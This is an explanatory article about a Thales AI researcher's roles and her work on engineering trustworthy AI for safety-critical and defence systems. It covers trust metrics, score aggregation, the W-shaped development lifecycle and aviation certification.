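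The hub's technical priorities have changed with the field. Its 2020 action plan had seven: trustworthy AI, hybrid AI, embedded AI, the evaluation of AI systems, data, learning algorithms, and the difference between causality and correlation. The 2022 roadmap dropped the last of these. Systematic Paris-Region's *Carte d'identité 2026* (2026) lists eight priorities. It drops learning algorithms and adds sustainable AI, language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The change makes sense for a hub whose members are mostly trying to use AI. Many of them can now start from a model that another company has trained, so they need to study the learning algorithm less and know more about what the model will do in their product.

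In 2025 the hub supported 16 projects, endorsed 6 and gained 19 new members. It held 6 events, with 32 talks and more than 200 participants. One endorsed project would build models that can be reused for many tasks involving tables of data, as language models are for text. One of the defence projects it supported would use AI agents to search critical software for security flaws, and another would develop a rugged French-made computer for running AI on vehicles, aircraft and ships. Systematic doesn't report how many of the six endorsed projects won funding, which would be a better test of the endorsement's value.

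The 2026 profile still lists Mattioli as president, though it misspells her surname as "Matiolli". Mellouk is still co-president, and three others who wrote the 2022 roadmap are vice-presidents.

### Other roles

ActuIA also connects her with the national research agency ANR, which funds academic projects, and with Elles bougent, an association that encourages girls and women to take up technical careers. In teaching, it mentions the engineering school ECE and the university PSL. It gives no dates or duties for any of the four. Its phrase for the teaching roles, "instances d'enseignement", suggests a seat on a board or committee more than regular lecturing.

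ActuIA also links her profile to its September 2020 announcement of a scientific committee for its magazine, so she was probably a member. There is no similar evidence that she held office in AfIA, the French association for AI. *AFIA*, a page from EurAI, the European federation of such associations, has an undated list of AfIA's officers that does not include her, and her biographies do not mention a post in the association.

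### Her position at Thales in 2026

Thales's undated page about her is headed "VP, Artificial Intelligence", but its first sentence describes her as a senior expert in AI. The 2017 biography lists her as director of research and senior expert in AI, and the speakers' bureau's page, which dates from 2019 or later, lists her as a senior expert. Neither mentions a vice-presidency, so vice-president is probably the more recent title. She may well hold both titles, with senior expert as a technical grade and vice-president as a rank.

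Thales has reorganised its AI work around cortAIx, which it calls an accelerator for AI in critical systems. It presented cortAIx publicly on 28 March 2024 (Thales, 2024). The group's AI research teams were working within cortAIx by June, when Thales announced a three-year partnership on generative AI with the CEA, a French public research body (Thales, 2024). Mickael Brossard, cortAIx's chief executive, says in an interview with Naval Group that Thales has already put AI into about a hundred products.

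Much of the recent news about cortAIx concerns defence. In November 2025 Dassault Aviation (2025) announced a partnership with cortAIx to develop AI for observation, situation analysis, decision-making and planning in crewed and uncrewed military aircraft. In February 2026 the warship builder Naval Group bought 20% of cortAIx France and joined its governance (Naval Group and Thales, 2026). CortAIx was also opening a centre for naval AI at Ollioules, on the Mediterranean coast.

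It is unclear whether Mattioli belongs to cortAIx. She had been attached to the technical directorate since 2010, and none of her biographies mentions the accelerator. In June 2026, Thales named her among 16 contributors to a company paper on AI for military command centres. *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle* describes AI as an assistant that supports commanders without replacing them.

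## Engineering AI that can be trusted in critical systems

Mattioli's recent papers are mostly about what a company must do before it puts AI into a system whose failure can kill. In *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, an article on Thales' website, she says a trustworthy product does everything it should do "and nothing more". Its maker must also supply evidence, since "simply saying that it works is not enough".

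The "nothing more" half is harder to prove. A tester can check that a landing aid finds the runway in ten thousand pictures, but can't check every possible picture without a runway to confirm that it never reports one. For conventional software, engineers address this by tracing, which links each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and each line back to a requirement. Any line without a matching requirement is suspect.

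*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a 2021 review, describes the move to machine learning as a shift from deduction to induction, since the rules now come from examples. The specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) adds that specifications for machine learning tend to be loose. This looseness is part of the technology's appeal, because developers can train a pedestrian detector without defining a pedestrian exactly, but it leaves testers without an exact statement to test against. Pagetti (2022), presenting a working group of AI and certification experts, reported that existing certification standards did not address the learning phase.

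### Adding written knowledge

After two decades of work on constraint solvers, Mattioli favours hybrid AI as a way to narrow this gap. She made the case in 2022 in *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, written with Gabriel Pedroza of the CEA, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of the car-parts maker Valeo and Bertrand Leroy of Renault. They thought research had strayed from knowledge-based methods towards data-driven ones. They called for stronger knowledge engineering, which means writing down what experts know in a form a program can use, and for hybrid methods that combine it with learning.

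Suppose a network labels an object in a camera image as a bird, but radar puts the object 1,000 metres away. If the object spans a hundredth of a radian in the image, it must be about 10 metres wide, and a written rule can reject the label because no bird is that size. An auditor can read the rule, and it holds even for images unlike any in the training data. But the rule needs a correct distance from the radar, and it cannot help if the network misses the object.

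Written knowledge is not always easy to certify either. In a later paper on the engineering lifecycle, Mattioli and her colleagues at Thales separate simple rule-based systems, which existing standards already cover, from complex reasoning engines and adaptive planners, which, like machine learning, need new methods. Engineers also have to test the interface between the two parts of a hybrid system. The 2022 paper proposes a conceptual scheme but reports no trial showing that a hybrid system is safer. Carnevali and Lippi (2024) independently reached a similar view in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence for Safety Engineering*, but that is also a position paper.

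### Putting a number on trust

To supply evidence, engineers need to know what to measure. Delaborde (2022), a frequent co-author of Mattioli's from the French national metrology laboratory, said in a workshop talk that accuracy and reliability had established scores, but that other notions, including safety, were "not fully defined yet".

The Confiance.ai programme tried to fill in the list. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues sorted two dozen attributes by engineering discipline on the poster for their 2022 paper, assigning provability, for instance, to the safety and cybersecurity specialists. A larger group including Mattioli, Delaborde and Henri Sohier of IRT SystemX then wrote *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (key performance indicators). They presented it at a symposium in March 2023, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published it in 2024. Mattioli was also a guest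 editor of *AI Trustworthiness Evaluation*, the collection of papers from that symposium.

A companion review, also from 2024 and with Mattioli among its authors, gives the measures in more detail. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, group the attributes under six headings:

| Attribute | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Quality of data and knowledge | Share of data items that are not missing |
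| Operability | Precision and recall |
| Dependability | Time in service divided by time in service plus downtime |
| Robustness | Performance after engineers add noise to the input |
| Explainability | How closely the explanation predicts the model's output |
| Human control | Principles such as privacy, without a formula |

How good a detector looks can depend on the measure used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain an aircraft, and a detector finds 90 of them but also raises 30 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real aircraft that it finds, is 0.90. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 0.75. Its accuracy, the share of all images that it classifies correctly, is 0.96. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet its accuracy would still be 0.90.

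Even specialists can confuse precision with recall. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) states that a precision close to 1 means the model missed no true positives, which is what recall measures. The 2024 review defines both terms correctly. The error is small, but the distinction matters on an aircraft, where missed objects are usually more dangerous than false detections.

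The main subject of the 2023 paper is how to combine the scores. The authors concede that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, since it has no unit and no reference quantity. They propose multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. First, the assessors arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trust at the root. Next, they choose a measure for each leaf. They then convert every result to a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (fully satisfied), and finally they combine the converted scores with an aggregation function F:

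u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

Here xᵢ is the raw result for attribute i, and uᵢ converts it to the common scale. F must give 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never fall when a score rises.

Many functions meet those conditions, including the plain average, and the average can mislead badly. If a system scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for explainability and 0.2 for robustness, its average is 0.67, which looks passable although one attribute has failed. Mattioli and her co-authors object to weighted sums on the related ground that they treat the criteria as independent. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight μ to every group of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. For the three scores above, it works out as

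0.2 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.2) × μ(accuracy and explainability).

All three attributes reach 0.2, so the first 0.2 counts in full. Only accuracy and explainability reach 0.9, so μ, the weight given to those two without the third, determines how much of the remaining 0.7 counts. If μ is 2/3, the result is the average again. If the assessors decide that accuracy and explainability are worth little in a fragile system and set μ at 0.2, the result drops to 0.34. At μ = 0 it equals the lowest score, 0.2.

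The method requires many judgements. Three attributes need six weights, one for each attribute and each pair, and six attributes need 62. The result is still a single number, so an engineer who sees 0.34 cannot tell which attribute failed. Setting a minimum score for each attribute would be a simpler way to catch the failure. The 2023 paper itself describes the aggregation step as "work in progress".

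Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues returned to the aggregation of scores the following year in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (2024). They based it on tropical algebra, the family of arithmetics that includes the (max,+) algebra of Mattioli's target-detection study in the 1990s. Another member of the family replaces addition with the minimum. This is presumably why they chose tropical algebra, since a good score cannot make up for a bad one when the minimum is used.

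Confiance.ai's public competition on weld inspection nevertheless used a weighted mean. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, on which Mattioli's name does not appear, gave performance 30% of the final score, robustness 25%, detection of unfamiliar images 20%, and the component's estimate of its own uncertainty 15%. Generalisation to new welds and the handling of gradual change counted for 5% each. A mean is a reasonable way to rank competitors but a poor basis for deciding whether to install one of them, because a component with no usable estimate of its uncertainty could still score 85 out of 100 if it was otherwise perfect. The organisers did account for safety in the performance measure, where the penalty for passing a defective weld was a hundred times the penalty for rejecting a sound one.

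One of Mattioli's co-authors has since moved further away from using a single score. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) proposes a set of trust metrics, many of which are "non-aggregative".

### From V to W

Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, published in January 2026, covers the whole process of building such a system. Mattioli wrote it with Patricia Besson, Fateh Kaakai, Michel Barreteau, Rémi Blanchette and Fabien Flacher, and a French edition, *Le cycle de vie de l'ingénierie de l'IA digne de confiance*, followed in June. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes the machine-learning steps.

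Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. The left arm runs down from general requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through tests, each checking the design at the same level. The W adds another V before this one. In the first V, engineers design, train and verify the algorithm on development computers. In the second, they build it into the software and hardware that will run it, and test it again.

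Thales's website presents the W as something the company is developing, but the paper cites a 2021 concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for it and takes the diagram from Confiance.ai. The paper's contribution seems to lie more in extending the approach to symbolic and hybrid AI and connecting it to the work that comes before and after.

The paper does not follow one function from start to finish, but a camera that warns a light aircraft's pilot of other aircraft can serve as an example, with invented figures.

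**Requirements.** If two aircraft fly straight towards each other at 60 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 120 metres every second. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to look, decide and turn, and the system is allowed 2 seconds to raise the alarm, it has to detect the other aircraft from 17 × 120 = 2,040 metres away. The safety analysis might also require it to detect at least 99% of aircraft at that distance.

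The **operational design domain** describes the conditions under which the component is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving, and Awadid and colleagues complain that many AI prototypes have a vague domain, or one defined only by what their training data happens to contain. In the Thales paper, engineers start from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly and also examine what the data covers. If the aircraft will fly over snow and the data has no snow, they must either collect data that includes it or exclude snowy ground from the domain.

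At 2,040 metres, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 19 pixels wide in a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. The engineers therefore need correctly labelled images of small, distant aircraft in all the conditions of the domain, and close-ups would be nearly useless. They may add synthetic images for rare situations, but must then show that these are close enough to reality.

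**Training and verification.** The engineers choose a type of model, train it, and perhaps prune or compress it so it can run on a small computer. Then they test it for accuracy on new images, for stability when the input changes slightly, and for coverage of the domain. These tests require many images. Three kinds of light, four of weather, four backgrounds and three sizes of aircraft make 144 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of aircraft in one combination, it must pass 299 independent tests without a miss. Testing all 144 combinations this way would take about 43,000 images, and successive frames of one video are hardly independent. The first V ends when the algorithm meets all its requirements on the development computers.

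**Implementation and tests on the target.** The algorithm becomes a design specification for the second V. Engineers implement it on the aircraft's own processor, repeat the earlier tests, and add others for memory, power consumption and maximum response time. These tests can uncover faults introduced at this stage. If someone shrinks the images to 1,000 pixels across to save time, the distant aircraft is less than 5 pixels wide and the detector may miss it. If the processor is slow, each extra second of processing reduces the warning distance by 120 metres.

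Testing continues after installation. The paper calls for the system to monitor itself in use, recognise when it has left its domain, and switch to a backup or reduce its functions. It predicts that such runtime assurance will increasingly compensate for what engineers cannot establish beforehand. It also accepts AI as an engineering tool, but advises against letting AI both write and validate the requirements, since it could repeat its own mistakes.

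If an enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, a detector that worked the day before will miss them until it is updated. The paper acknowledges that going through the entire W lifecycle for each rapid update is infeasible because of the time and cost. It calls on industry and the certifying authorities to develop methods that make the trade-off between safety and the mission explicit, and that report the remaining risk to whoever must accept it, such as a military command. The lifecycle is therefore least complete for the rapid updates that some of Thales's defence customers would need.

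### The pilot's decision

In *It is vital that humans remain at the centre*, an interview Thales published ahead of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Mattioli described AI as a complement to human expertise. She said operators could hand over non-critical functions and, in "some carefully controlled instances", critical ones, which would give them more time to think. She also said people should remain at the centre of decisions.

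She also required explanations to come in real time, not just afterwards. If a digital co-pilot recommends a manoeuvre, the pilot must quickly understand why to decide whether to follow it. In the collision example, reading the explanation would use up some of the 15 seconds, so the pilot would need something like "Traffic ahead, turn right" rather than a map of the pixels that influenced the network. But a short explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and Awadid and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can hide bias and produce unwarranted trust. A pilot who has no time to check the explanation may have only formal control.

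On cybersecurity, she said attackers could target the training data as well as the system, and that Thales employs ethical hackers to look for weaknesses in its AI. The lifecycle paper adds that safety and security are harder to separate here, since a hostile act and an unusual natural condition can both alter the input and produce the same wrong output.

### Objections and the aviation standard

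There is little evidence that all this works. The lifecycle paper reports no trials, error rates or comparisons with other methods. IRT SystemX's *IA de confiance* (2025) describes the Confiance.ai methodology as proven and validated on industrial cases, but the institute coordinated the programme. Thales also has an interest. The lifecycle paper mentions the company's own neural processor and calls AI services, which the supplier keeps updating, a "strategic industrial necessity". Such services make technical sense because models go out of date, but they also bring in revenue for longer than a product sold once.

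Researchers elsewhere have questioned the idea of trustworthy AI itself. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the European guidelines behind many assessment frameworks assume that an AI system can be an object of human trust, and it cites the 2024 attributes paper as an example of such a framework. Mattioli and her co-authors had already given a fairly good reply in their 2023 paper, which distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, defined as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations verifiably. An engineer can test for trustworthiness without settling whether anyone ought to trust a machine, although the definition leaves open whose expectations count.

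AI agents, which use tools and act over long periods, pose another difficulty. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that their trustworthiness is not a static property of a model, and judges them by how well they withstand disturbances and recover. This is a problem for any score that engineers calculate once before delivery, but less of a problem for the lifecycle, which includes monitoring during use.

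The regulator's caution is the most practical limit. Kaakai says on Thales's website that flight controls in commercial aircraft contain no AI, and Thales reports that EASA does not currently envisage authorising it for the most critical functions. He says many other functions suit AI, including object detection and decision support, and calls choosing them well "a first layer of safety". This is sensible, but he also says that passengers can board because a framework "guarantees" safe integration, which is a stronger word than the paper he co-wrote supports.

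Aviation also needs an agreed standard for judging such systems. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, has been preparing one with its American counterpart SAE. The standard, AS6983, would cover the development and certification of safety-related aviation products that contain AI. Thales co-chairs the EUROCAE working group with Airbus, so it is helping to write the rules for products it hopes to sell. Its involvement gives the group practical knowledge but makes EASA's independent judgement more important. Thales's article about the January 2026 paper describes the group as "defining" the standard, which suggests it was unfinished then. It is unclear whether EUROCAE and SAE have published it since.
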